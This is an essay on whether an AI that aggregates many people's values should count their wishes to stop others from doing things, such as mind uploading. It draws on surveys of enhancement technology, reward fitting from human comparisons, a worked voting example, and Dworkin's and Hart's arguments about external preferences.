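# Personal aversion and condemnation of others when AI aggregates human values

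## Not wanting it for oneself and wanting others stopped

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, with or without the end of the biological body. Nobody can do it yet, but some people already find the idea revolting. They may want not to be uploaded themselves, and they may also want to stop others from doing it. Ruth, for example, would refuse uploading if a clinic offered it, but she thinks other people should decide for themselves. Daniel feels the same revulsion and would also refuse, but he wants uploading banned everywhere.

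Ruth's attitude is self-regarding aversion, which means not wanting something to happen to oneself or to be part of one's own life. Daniel shares this aversion and also has condemnation, which means wanting someone to prevent other people from doing or becoming something, or to punish them for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made nearly the same distinction between personal preferences, which The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* defines as preferences about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get.

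Condemnation, in this sense, describes what a person wants done, whatever the motive. Daniel may want uploading stopped because he despises people who upload, or because he believes the procedure kills them and wants to save their lives.

The difference between Ruth and Daniel hardly matters while each decides only for themselves, since neither uploads. It starts to matter with an AI that acts on everyone's values, because such an AI might be able to give Daniel the ban he wants.

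### Attitudes between the two

Many people fall somewhere between Ruth and Daniel. The mildest attitude is distaste at hearing about uploading. Someone with this attitude grimaces and changes the subject but makes no demands of others.

Others judge uploading to be wrong and still don't want anyone to stop it. Philosophers call this toleration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* says that toleration requires objection, so someone who approves of uploading or is indifferent to it has nothing to tolerate. The entry distinguishes practices one agrees with, those one finds wrong but can put up with, and those one finds intolerable. It also says that a powerless minority can be tolerant, provided it would leave others alone if it had the power to interfere. The tolerant objector therefore differs from Daniel in what each would do with power, and an AI that acted on people's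 values would give each of them a little.

A third attitude is not wanting to live near uploaded people or the machines that run them. Roth's *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) describes a similar attitude to prostitution and pornography, which mixes revulsion at commercial sex with worry about the neighbourhoods where people sell it. I would tentatively class this attitude as a preference about one's own surroundings, though satisfying it may require other people to move.

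A real vote can combine personal aversion with a wish to stop others. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 per cent to stop restaurants from serving horse meat. Roth writes that many of them did not wish to eat horse themselves and also found it repugnant that anyone else should. Their own aversion needed no law, because they could order something else. The law's added effect was to restrict what other people could order. It was not about food safety or cruelty, and it left people free to kill horses for other purposes and apparently to sell horse meat as pet food.

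Bans of this kind can apply to people who willingly take part. In 1995 the French Council of State upheld local bans on dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment in which people throw a dwarf, ruling that it affronted human dignity. A dwarf who had earned his living by being thrown complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He argued that France had no other work for dwarves and that dignity consists in having a job, but the committee sided with France.

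Disgust is a poor guide to whether a person only wants to avoid something or also wants others stopped from doing it. Roth's 2026 book, *Moral Economics*, concerns deals that all parties want and that others think nobody should be allowed to make. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Roth treats this repugnance as different from disgust. But moral objections can also come with disgust. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance*, a paper on engineered materials that contain living cells, gives human cloning as an example. People who think cloning conflicts with human dignity often feel moral disgust at it, which can produce a physical response. Ruth and Daniel may therefore have the same physical reaction even if their attitudes differ.

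### What uploading would involve

Researchers working towards something like uploading usually call it whole brain emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation must do so by implementing the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A true emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none.

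Brain emulation still has a long way to go. To map a brain's wiring in enough detail, scientists chemically preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. They have done this for whole adult fruit flies. No method has yet recorded the individual signals of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by a researcher who spent a year on the subject, considers it plausible that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

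Today's mapping methods destroy the brain, so anyone uploaded by similar methods would die in the process. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious or preserve the personality. Daniel's belief that uploading kills people is therefore not silly, even if someone who wants to upload rejects it.

The best-known survey measure of attitudes to uploading covers neither Ruth's wish nor Daniel's. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) had 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his nerve cells one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then rated nine statements from 1 to 7, such as that the scientist's decision was appalling, and the average gave a score for moral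 approval. People who didn't believe in an afterlife scored 4.58, people who were unsure 4.21 and believers 3.91. Participants were judging what somebody else did, so Ruth, Daniel and a tolerant objector could all have given the lowest mark.

Uploading tends to come up in discussions of a "post-AGI" world, where AI can do nearly all human work and material goods are very abundant. In a poor society, people might object to uploading because the computers use electricity that hospitals need. With such abundance, a person who uploads takes little from anyone who doesn't, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how people ought to live.

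### How an AI comes to combine many people's values

Value aggregation is any procedure that combines many people's preferences or values into one guide for an AI's conduct. It is a newer concern than getting an AI to do what its user wants. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical work on aligning AI with human values deals with one person and one machine, and argue that researchers also need to consider aligning AI with a range of voices.

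Developers already aggregate, often without describing it that way. A common method of training chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Software then fits a numerical score, the reward, to every answer, so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how many people prefer one to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

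Here r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to give answers that get a high reward.

If everyone roughly agrees, fitting a reward to people's comparisons measures a shared opinion through some noise. If people really disagree, it becomes closer to an election, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, identify the voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and software that can assign any score to any answer, the fitted reward ranks answers exactly by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, which instead produces the Copeland rule, where answers are ranked by how many head-to-head majority contests they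 win.

Neither rule records how strongly people feel or why. An answer in favour of banning uploading is recorded the same way whether the person wants to stop others from uploading or misread the question as being about herself.

Developers can also aggregate values more openly. Some companies train models on a written list of principles, called a "constitution", and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of that list as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. The candidates could include both "nobody should be allowed to upload" and "nobody should have to upload".

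### A town of 100

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the result can depend on condemnation. In a town of 100 people, ten want to upload, and each values it at 8 units. Thirty, like Ruth, are averse to uploading themselves but don't want to stop others. Sixty, like Daniel, are averse to it and also want it prevented, and each values the prevention at 2 units. The units measure how much a person cares, and the example makes the large assumption that they can be compared between people.

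The table measures each policy against a ban, under which nobody uploads.

| Group | People | Uploading permitted | Uploading compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to upload | 10 | +8 each | +8 each |
| Averse for themselves only | 30 | 0 | −20 each |
| Averse, and want it prevented | 60 | 0 for their own lives; −2 each for what others do | −20 each for their own lives |

If the choice is between a ban and permission, and every preference counts, the ten who want to upload contribute 10 × 8 = 80 units for permission, and the sixty contribute 60 × 2 = 120 units for the ban. The thirty have nothing at stake, because permission does not oblige them to do anything. The ban wins by 120 to 80.

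If we count only preferences about one's own life, the ten still have their 80 units. The sixty and the thirty contribute nothing, because no one would upload them under permission, so permission wins by 80 to 0.

The second count leaves out condemnation, but it still counts people's revulsion about their own lives in full whenever a policy would affect them. Permitting uploading doesn't affect the ninety averse people in this way, but compulsory uploading would. Suppose the town proposed to upload everyone, and this would be 20 units worse for each of the ninety. The total against compulsion would be 90 × 20 = 1,800 units, compared with the same 80 in favor, so the proposal would lose even with all condemnation left out.

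The result depends on how we classify the attitudes in between. Suppose 45 of the sixty objected to living beside the machines, at 2 units each, and had no view on machines elsewhere. That is arguably a preference about their own lives. It comes to 90 units, and the ban again beats permission even with condemnation left out. A town that noticed this would look for a less restrictive remedy than a ban, such as putting the machines outside town.

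Counting people rather than weighing how strongly they care makes things worse for the ten. Under the Borda rule, with indifferent people split evenly between the options, the ban scores 75 per cent and permission 25 per cent, and these scores would be the same even if each of the ten valued uploading at 800 units.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a harsher version of the same problem, which the law professor Chang (2000) retells in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. A prejudiced majority dislikes even knowing that a minority is present. If one simply adds up satisfactions, removing the minority may come out as the better policy. R. M. Hare, who defended adding up satisfactions, replied that no real majority hates intensely enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang answers that the hatred needn't be intense, because with enough people who hate and few enough victims, the total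 will still favor removal.

That answer is stronger when the aggregator is an AI serving the whole world. Suppose a million people want to upload, with a strength of 8 units each, and five billion disapprove, with a strength of 0.002 units each. The disapprovers win by 10 million units to 8 million, even though each one's distaste is only one four-thousandth as strong as the wish it opposes. Giving condemnation less weight only changes the numbers at which this happens.

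An AI that aggregates values could count only what people want for their own lives. This would protect the ten, and the thirty would lose nothing. It would also fit John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. But it would give no weight to a moral conviction held by sixty people out of a hundred, including those who hold it because they think their neighbours are about to die. Taken literally, it would also exclude a mother's wish that her son do well, since that is a preference about somebody else. If the AI does count some preferences about other people, someone has to decide which ones, and on what grounds Daniel's is or isn't one of them.

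## How far the two attitudes come apart in people

In the town of 100, thirty people were like Ruth and sixty were like Daniel, but that split was an assumption. An AI that ignores condemnation will overrule most of the people who feel strongly if nearly everyone who shuns uploading also wants it stopped, but few of them if most are like Ruth. Evidence on the real split comes mainly from surveys and laboratory studies, and much of it concerns technologies that only partly resemble uploading.

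### Brain chips and enhancement drugs

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, published in March 2022, reports a survey in which the same public answered both kinds of question. Pew polled 10,260 American adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*. Some questions were about computer chips in the brain that would let healthy people process information faster and more accurately.

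| Question | Less favourable answer | More favourable answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you want a chip yourself? | 78% no | 20% yes | – |
| Would wide use be good or bad for society? | 56% bad | 13% good | 31% |
| Is wide use "meddling with nature", or one more way of bettering ourselves? | 63% meddling, and crosses a line | 35% bettering ourselves | – |
| If chips spread, would you worry more that government regulates too little or too much? | 50% too little | 47% too much | – |

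The first two rows show that 78 per cent of adults refused a chip for themselves, while only 56 per cent called wide use bad for society. So at least 22 per cent, unlike Daniel, refused one without calling wide use bad. Many of these people were probably unsure about wide use rather than tolerant of it.

People can call something bad for society without wanting to ban it. Pew did not ask about a ban, but the questions in the last two rows come closer. The 63 per cent who thought chips cross a line and the 47 per cent who worried more about too much regulation than too little add up to 110 per cent, so at least a tenth of adults must have held both views. They look like tolerant objectors. The exact size of this group is uncertain, because many people might have taken "regulation" to mean safety testing. In a separate question, 83 per cent wanted stricter testing for the chips than for medical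 devices.

The public also divides differently on the two judgements. Among highly religious Americans, 81 per cent thought the chips meddled with nature, compared with half of the least religious. Opinion on regulation split by party. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, 64 per cent feared too little regulation, while 62 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners feared too much.

Some people may oppose other people's chips because of how wide use would affect their own lives. Six in ten Americans expected that if chips became common, most people would feel pressure to get one. Someone who only wants to be left alone therefore has a reason to dislike wide use, and she might call it bad for society without caring whether any particular stranger gets one. A poll that records only her answer about society would group her with Daniel.

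Much of the opposition also depended on what the chip was for. Seventy-seven per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and 64 per cent favoured them for age-related mental decline. For the chips that speed up thinking, 59 per cent said wide use would be more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off. Most respondents' answers don't fit a rule that nobody should ever have a machine in their brain.

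Drugs are a more direct test, because people can say both whether they would take one and whether it should be legal. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and mental traits. People were most reluctant to change traits they thought fundamental to who they are, such as ease in company, and less reluctant to change traits such as the ability to concentrate. How morally acceptable they found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it legal, but did not predict whether they would take it.

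So the reasons for refusing a drug and the reasons for wanting it banned were largely separate. Someone might refuse a pill for shyness because she would no longer feel like herself, but not object to others taking it. Another person might think concentration pills are unfair, want them banned, and still take one before an exam. Young people's views on mild enhancements may not apply to something as drastic as uploading, but the study does show that people can hold one attitude without the other.

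### Who condemns uploading

The main evidence on uploading itself is about who disapproves when somebody else does it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) told the story of the scientist and his tiny robots to 952 people in four studies. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online for the pilot, 160 and 221 visitors to a public library near Helsinki for the next two studies, and 303 people reached through Finnish student associations for the last.

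In the pilot, people rated ten statements, including that the scientist's actions were irresponsible and that what he did should be illegal. The later studies used nine, including that he should be punished. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score. Ruth should reject the statements about law and punishment even if she agrees with the others, but a single score doesn't show that difference.

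The answers correlated so closely that, statistically, they behaved like one attitude. This is some evidence that people who think uploading is wrong are also more willing to see it outlawed, but it doesn't show how many want it outlawed. If everyone rated the wrongness of the act two points higher than the case for punishment, the two answers would still correlate perfectly, and hardly anyone might want punishment.

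The most consistent predictor of disapproval was concern for purity, measured with questions about topics such as chastity and decency. In the pilot, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale was associated with a quarter of a point more disapproval, after controlling for religiosity and interest in science fiction. Purity also predicted disapproval in the other three studies, and interest in science fiction predicted approval in all four.

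Disgust mattered in a narrower way than one might expect. The researchers measured sensitivity to three kinds of disgust:

- sexual disgust, for example at overhearing strangers having sex
- disgust at sources of infection, for example at stepping in dog mess
- moral disgust, for example at someone shoplifting a candy bar

Only sexual disgust predicted disapproval of uploading, and it did so in both studies that included it. Fear of catching diseases, which the pilot measured separately, did not predict it. Most people did not find the act very repellent, and average ratings of how disgusting or dirty it was were between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7.

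I wouldn't put too much weight on these predictors. In the last study, purity, sexual disgust and science fiction together accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in people's scores. None of the four samples was nationally representative. The researchers tested many variables without specific hypotheses, and several that predicted disapproval in one study failed to do so in another.

It made no detectable difference whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, although each version had only about forty readers. In another experiment, some people read that his heart kept beating and others that it stopped. That made no difference either, but his brain stopped in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether people like Daniel object because they think uploading kills the person.

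Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide approved more of mind uploading, and conclude that people don't see uploading as dying. But as they describe their suicide scale, a higher score means more approval of suicide, and one of its four statements is that people should have the right to take their own lives. If that description is right, the people who approved more of uploading were also more willing to let others end their lives, which looks more like a general willingness to leave people alone. The link disappeared once the analysis controlled for purity and other moral concerns.

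People who were more anxious about death also tended to approve of uploading, though this link weakened when the researchers added disgust to the analysis. They may want the option themselves. In the 2023 survey, Laakasuo and colleagues found lower approval among people who may have less need of uploading. Among believers in an afterlife, those who also felt strongly that their lives mattered approved least. Both groups may be judging the scientist partly by what uploading would do for them, but neither study asked whether participants would want to upload their own minds.

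### How a taste becomes a moral demand

Some people avoid something for years because of taste or health and then come to think it wrong. The psychologist Paul Rozin called this moralization, and gave smoking in America as an example. In 1997 he and two colleagues compared people who avoided meat for their health with people who avoided it for moral reasons. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods.

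If moral conviction can make meat disgusting, then disgust at uploading may come after the judgement that it is wrong. Comparing two groups at a single point in time can't show which came first. Moral conviction also doesn't necessarily lead someone to Daniel's position, since many moral vegetarians eat with friends who order steak and would vote against a ban on meat.

Other people do go from aversion to wanting a ban, at least when answering a survey. In a 2016 study of American attitudes to genetically modified food by Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Rozin, 64 per cent of the sample opposed it. Of those opponents, 71 per cent (45 per cent of the whole sample) agreed that it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. These absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers allowed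 for how people weighed risks against benefits.

Among opponents of modified food, then, Daniels seem to outnumber Ruths, which is a reason for caution about generalising from enhancement drugs. I discount this evidence a little for two reasons. First, people can easily agree that something should be prohibited whatever the benefits if they haven't pictured a benefit that would tempt them. Second, shoppers often can't tell which products contain modified ingredients, so a ban may be the simplest way for them to avoid eating those ingredients. Uploading is different, since Ruth would know whether anyone had uploaded her.

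### Why people condemn acts that don't touch them

It's easy to see why people avoid doing what revolts them, but psychologists disagree about why people would also spend effort on stopping a stranger from doing it.

Joshua Tybur, Debra Lieberman, Robert Kurzban and Peter DeScioli argued in 2013 that disgust evolved to help people avoid disease, choose sexual partners and make moral judgements. This would help to explain why sexual disgust and disgust at dirt can have such different effects on attitudes to uploading. It also suggests one way aversion might grow into condemnation, since people who would never do something because it disgusts them give up nothing when it becomes illegal.

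In a separate paper of the same year, DeScioli and Kurzban started from the problem bystanders face when two people quarrel and everyone nearby has to decide whom to support. If each bystander backs their own friends, the fight grows, and if everyone backs the stronger party, the strong can do as they like. Bystanders can avoid both outcomes by siding against whoever broke a rule that everybody knows. The rule only has to be public, so that people expect others to condemn the same act, and doesn't have to prevent any harm.

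The two accounts overlap and share two authors, but they emphasize different causes of condemnation. If disgust is the main cause, people who are easily disgusted should go on condemning uploading whatever their neighbours think. If taking sides is the main cause, condemnation should depend on what people believe others condemn, and it could collapse quickly once they learn that few others do. Laakasuo and colleagues measured disgust but not beliefs about other people's views, so their results can't show which is the main cause.

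Purity rules seem to be mostly about what people do to themselves. Alek Chakroff, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people tend to see wrongs against oneself as impure and wrongs against others as harmful. But a rule about what people may do to their own bodies still applies to everyone, so a person who cares about purity need not be like Ruth, whose rule covers only her own conduct. Daniel's objection may rest on such a purity rule. He thinks the scientist has defiled himself, and he could think so even if no one else had suffered.

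### Restricting others by one's own standard

Daniel might also want a ban because he thinks it would be good for other people. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels studied this motive in the laboratory, where they could remove most other reasons to interfere (*What Motivates Paternalism?*, 2021).

In Cologne in 2018, 303 people decided which options a stranger would be allowed to choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with a payment six months later. One set offered nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. Participants could remove options, as long as they left at least one. They gained nothing whether they removed options or not, and they could advise the stranger instead of removing options.

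Thirty-eight per cent of participants never removed an option, 45 per cent only ever imposed a minimum level of patience, and the rest restricted choices in other ways. Across the main decisions, participants removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time and the most patient one 5 per cent of the time. When they restricted a stranger's options, they said in 65 per cent of cases that the smaller set of options was better for the stranger.

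The people who never restricted anyone advised against impatient options about as often as other participants did. When the researchers made everybody pick a single option for a stranger, the picks of those who never restricted followed the same pattern as the picks of those who did. One participant explained, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion." The two groups differed in whether they were willing to impose their view, as do the tolerant objector and Daniel.

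A few days before the laboratory session, Ambuehl and colleagues measured how patient the participants were with their own money. Patience didn't predict whether someone would restrict others. But among those who did, the most patient allowed a stranger about €1 less up front than the least patient, where the largest amount on offer was €5 or €6. The researchers call this ideals-projective paternalism, in which people impose on others the standard they aspire to themselves. If people had been trying to protect others from weaknesses they had themselves, the impatient ones should have been the strictest.

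Part of this comes from participants wrongly expecting strangers to choose much as they would, so the most patient thought their restrictions would affect few people. In that group, 30 per cent underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient. Learning how people really choose did not reduce the bias. Participants did pay some attention to what individuals said about themselves, allowing more money up front to impatient people who were happy being impatient than to those who regretted it.

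The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked about real policies. Participants living in Germany rated taxes that Switzerland might impose, which they would mostly not have to pay. Non-smokers rated a tobacco tax nearly one point higher than smokers did, on a scale from −2 to 2. People who seldom drank heavily were more supportive of an alcohol tax. People who imposed more patience in the laboratory also tended to favour such taxes. On average, then, people who avoid something are somewhat more willing to make it harder for others to get. People might also favour tobacco and alcohol taxes for other reasons, such as protecting bystanders, but that explanation doesn't apply to the laboratory choices.

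These participants were mostly students, and people don't find it revolting to take €4 now instead of €15 later. I would guess projection is at least as strong for uploading, where people know less about those who want it.

### What a vote for a ban may mean

The sixty people in the town who wanted uploading stopped could have different reasons for voting to ban it. One might think uploading defiles a person and should be illegal even if everyone who did it was delighted. Another might expect employers to favour uploaded workers until she had no real choice but to upload. A third might be unable to imagine wanting to be uploaded, assume that nobody truly could, and so see the ban as rescuing people.

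Only the first clearly expresses a moral view about uploading itself. The second wants protection for her own life, and a rule against pressure might satisfy her as well as a ban would. The third holds a belief about other people that may be false, and an AI that recorded his vote as a moral conviction would be treating that belief as one of his values.

Projection can't always be explained away like this. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that a person may impose her ideals on others because she thinks they share them, or because she thinks her ideals are right and theirs are wrong. Telling the second kind of person what her neighbours want would not change her mind, and her vote expresses a moral view as much as the vote of someone who talks of defilement.

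### Imagined technologies and free opinions

People's answers about imagined technologies may change once those technologies exist. Only 5 per cent of Americans told Pew that they had heard a lot about brain chips for faster thinking, and 32 per cent had heard a little, so most were giving an opinion about something they had just learned of from a questionnaire. People asked about uploading also have to imagine an experience nobody has had.

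Familiarity has softened some reactions of this kind. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, which discusses gadgets that people place inside their bodies, notes that eyeglasses were once controversial and that pacemakers are now generally accepted, although devices in the body can still cause disgust. It leaves open whether non-medical implants will also become accepted. Attitudes don't always soften over time. In 2016 about two-thirds of Americans told Pew they wouldn't want a brain chip to improve their concentration, and in 2021 78 per cent said so, though the question was worded differently.

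The people in these studies who wanted uploading punished also did not have to pay for police, and the people in Cologne gave up nothing when they removed a stranger's options. Ambuehl and colleagues leave for future research how much people would sacrifice to impose such restrictions. The town's result depended on that amount. Each of the sixty put 2 units on the ban, and if each had put less than about 1.3, the ten who wanted to upload would have won.

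## Dworkin's case for leaving out preferences about other people

If the town left the sixty's wish to stop others out of the count, it would not matter how much they would give up for a ban on uploading. Ronald Dworkin made the best-known argument for excluding such wishes in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He was writing about legislatures and courts, and a case about race led him to the argument.

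### Two law schools

In 1945 the University of Texas law school turned away a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved the school for white students. The United States Supreme Court held that this violated his right to the equal protection of the laws. In 1970 a Jewish man named DeFunis applied to the University of Washington law school, which rejected him although it would have admitted a black or Filipino applicant with the same scores. Dworkin argued in a February 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, later a chapter of his book, that Texas had wronged Sweatt but Washington had not wronged DeFunis.

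Washington's defence seemed to work for Texas too. Washington could say that its policy denied DeFunis a place but gave the community more black lawyers, who would improve legal services for black people and reduce social tension. Dworkin imagined an unprejudiced Texas admissions committee reasoning similarly that corporate law firms needed lawyers but would lose their clients if they hired black ones, and that former students would give less to a school that admitted black students. In both defences the community gains more than the rejected applicant loses.

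Dworkin answered by looking at where the gains come from. DeBell (2006) explains in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* that the donors and clients would have withdrawn their money only because they gave black people less concern and respect than white people. The gains to Texas therefore depended on external preferences. Washington could defend its policy without relying on such preferences, by pointing to better legal services or by arguing directly that a more equal community is more just.

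People can also favour the same policy for different reasons. In an example of Dworkin's that DeBell quotes, a white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people and dislikes seeing the races mix, which is an external preference.

### The argument in steps

*Taking Rights Seriously* also gives a milder example, in which a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who don't swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre is immoral.

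Suppose ten swimmers each put 5 units on the pool, and twelve theatregoers each put 5 units on the theatre. Twenty other people would use neither, but they think plays corrupt the audience, and each puts 1 unit on the pool. If the town counts only what people want for themselves, the theatre wins by 60 to 50. If it counts everything, the pool wins by 70 to 60, and the theatregoers lose because of people who would never enter either building. (The numbers are invented.)

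Dworkin's argument against the second count runs roughly as follows.

1. Adding up preferences is an attractive way to make public decisions because it treats people as equals. Everyone's preferences go on the same scales, and only their strength affects their weight.
2. Some preferences are about what other people should get or how they should live.
3. If the sum includes these, what a person gets depends partly on whether other people love or despise her or her way of life.
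4. A procedure that gives people more or less for that reason does not treat them as equals.
5. So a procedure that includes external preferences loses the feature that made adding up attractive.
6. So the procedure should leave external preferences out. Where nobody can separate them from personal ones, the law should instead give people rights that block the decisions external preferences would probably settle.

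Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. Step 1 is open to challenge, because someone might favour adding up preferences simply because it is good when people get what they want. Equality would then be a side effect, and losing it might not matter much. The argument depends mostly on step 4, which most of Dworkin's critics attack.

Step 6 has two remedies because Dworkin had elections in mind. A ballot doesn't show why someone voted as she did, so a legislature can't subtract the part that reflects external preferences, but courts can still protect the liberties that prejudice is likely to threaten. An AI that aggregates values might be able to ask people for their reasons and then try the more direct remedy of leaving some preferences out.

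### Is anything counted twice?

Dworkin called the fault in counting preferences about other people "double counting". The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy illustrates it with money. In a fair sum, my wish to be rich should count and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not.

The label "double counting" is misleading, because my wish that you be poor goes into the sum only once, as does the wish of each of the twenty people who disapprove of plays. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this objection in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979). He added that excluding such preferences undercounts the people who hold them, and so fails to treat them as equals.

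Dworkin replied to Hart in 1981 in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (reprinted in 1985 as "Do We Have a Right to Pornography?"). In his example, a constitution that gave a woman called Sarah's preferences twice the weight of anyone else's would be plainly unequal. But suppose the constitution treats everybody alike, and a surprising number of people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count double. If the count includes their wish, Sarah will get much more than she otherwise would.

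A little algebra shows what happens. Let p be how far Sarah gets what she wants for her own life, and suppose that n other people each care about p with strength a. The total for the community is then

total = everyone else's personal satisfaction + (1 + n × a) × p

If 100 admirers each care at a strength of 0.01, they raise Sarah's weight from 1 to 2. If those 100 people hate her at the same strength instead, her weight falls to 0 and her wishes don't affect the total. With 200 people hating her this much, her weight is −1, and the total rises whenever her wishes go unmet.

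So Hart is right that each preference enters the sum only once, but the result can still respond to Sarah as if she were two people, as Dworkin says. Whether that is unfair depends on step 4, not on the label "double counting". Dworkin more or less accepted this in 1981, when he wrote that he would not press the phrase, which he had meant as a summary of his argument rather than an argument in itself.

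Dworkin's reply to Hart's charge of undercounting matters more for AI. He conceded that Hart would have a point if people had votes. Someone who uses her only vote for Sarah has none left for herself, so if officials discard it, she loses her equal share of power. Preferences in a utilitarian sum work differently, because reporting an extra preference doesn't weaken a person's other preferences. If officials drop the extra one, her preferences about her own life still count as much as anyone else's.

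Many ways of aggregating values are closer to votes. Suppose an AI gives everybody 100 points to spread over the things they care about, and Daniel puts 30 of his on a ban on uploading. If the AI leaves those out, he has 70 points for his own life while other people have 100. The AI could scale his remaining points back up to 100, but someone who had put all 100 on the ban would still have no influence. The comparisons that developers use to train chatbots are also like votes, since each one records only which of two answers a person picked. Hart's complaint has a good deal of force for these methods.

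### The Nazi's preference

The 1981 essay also argues that counting such preferences is inconsistent as well as unfair. Dworkin imagines a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian might say that he can count this preference without agreeing with it, because the Nazi's disappointment is real even though his theory is false, and it counts as much as anybody else's.

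Dworkin thinks this reply is too quick. Someone who treats adding up preferences as a theory of justice holds that nobody is more entitled than anybody else to have their preferences satisfied. The Nazi's theory contradicts that, so officials who accept the utilitarian theory must think the Nazi's theory false and should try to defeat it. But if they count his preference like any other, they should also try just as hard to satisfy it. They can't consistently accept both duties.

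A utilitarian can be neutral in ordinary disagreements about how to live, such as poetry versus push-pin, a simple game, because neither taste includes a view about who is entitled to what. The Nazi's preference does include such a view, so it competes with the utilitarian's own theory, and Dworkin thinks nobody can be neutral between his own theory and a rival.

Dworkin extends the argument to people who want to ban homosexual relationships or pornography because they find those ways of life degrading. On the utilitarian theory, nobody's ambitions for their own life have a weaker claim on resources and opportunities than anyone else's, unless that results from counting everyone's preferences equally. Officials who accept the theory therefore can't count anyone's wish that some ambitions have a weaker claim. From this Dworkin derives a right to moral independence, which is people's right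 not to lose goods, opportunities or liberties just because officials or fellow citizens think their ideas about how to live their own lives are ignoble or wrong.

*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), a critical article in *Utilitas*, doubts that counting the Nazi's preference involves a contradiction. If the preference went into the sum and won, officials would carry out Nazi policy because enough people wanted it. The Nazi thinks his policy is right however many people want it, so winning this way would undermine his claim to be right.

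This objection seems logically sound. An official can believe that a policy's supporters are mistaken and also that their numbers justify it, as democratic officials often do. There is still a strong moral objection, because most people who believe that Jews are the equals of everyone else will also think it wrong for Jews to get less because their neighbours believe otherwise. But the moral objection repeats step 4, with a vivid example that makes that step very hard to reject.

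Other arguments can support step 4 without a contradiction. The 1994 article cites Joel Feinberg, who would exclude moralistic preferences because laws based on them take away people's autonomy. Chang retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen about the source of a person's satisfaction. In one society the government gives a rich person's money to a poor one, and in another it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person's total satisfaction is the same in both societies, so anyone who sees a moral difference must think that something besides the totals matters.

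Daniel's case also differs from the Nazi's. The Nazi thinks that Jews count for less. If Daniel wants uploading banned because he believes it kills people, he may think that those who want to upload count as much as he does. In the Cologne experiment on paternalism, most participants who restricted a stranger's options likewise said they were doing it for the stranger's good. Whether Daniel's view conflicts with the aggregator's own theory depends on the aggregator's goal. If the goal is to give people what they want, Daniel rejects it, at least for those who want to upload. If the goal is to do what is good for people, he shares it and makes a disputed claim about how to reach it. Counting the people who believe that claim is a poor way to find out whether it is true.

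### Hart on liberty

Hart disagreed more deeply about why a ban like the one on homosexual relationships is wrong. Dworkin traces the wrong to inequality, which Hart called "fantastic". On Hart's view, as Dworkin reports it, the wrong is that people lose an important liberty. If the wrong were inequality, a tyrant who had banned one religion could cure it by banning all of them. A ban on uploading would likewise apply to everyone in the town, including the ninety who don't want to upload.

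Hart also denied that outvoting a minority insults it. In his view, officials who restrict a minority because the total of preferences went against it are telling its members only that there are too few of them.

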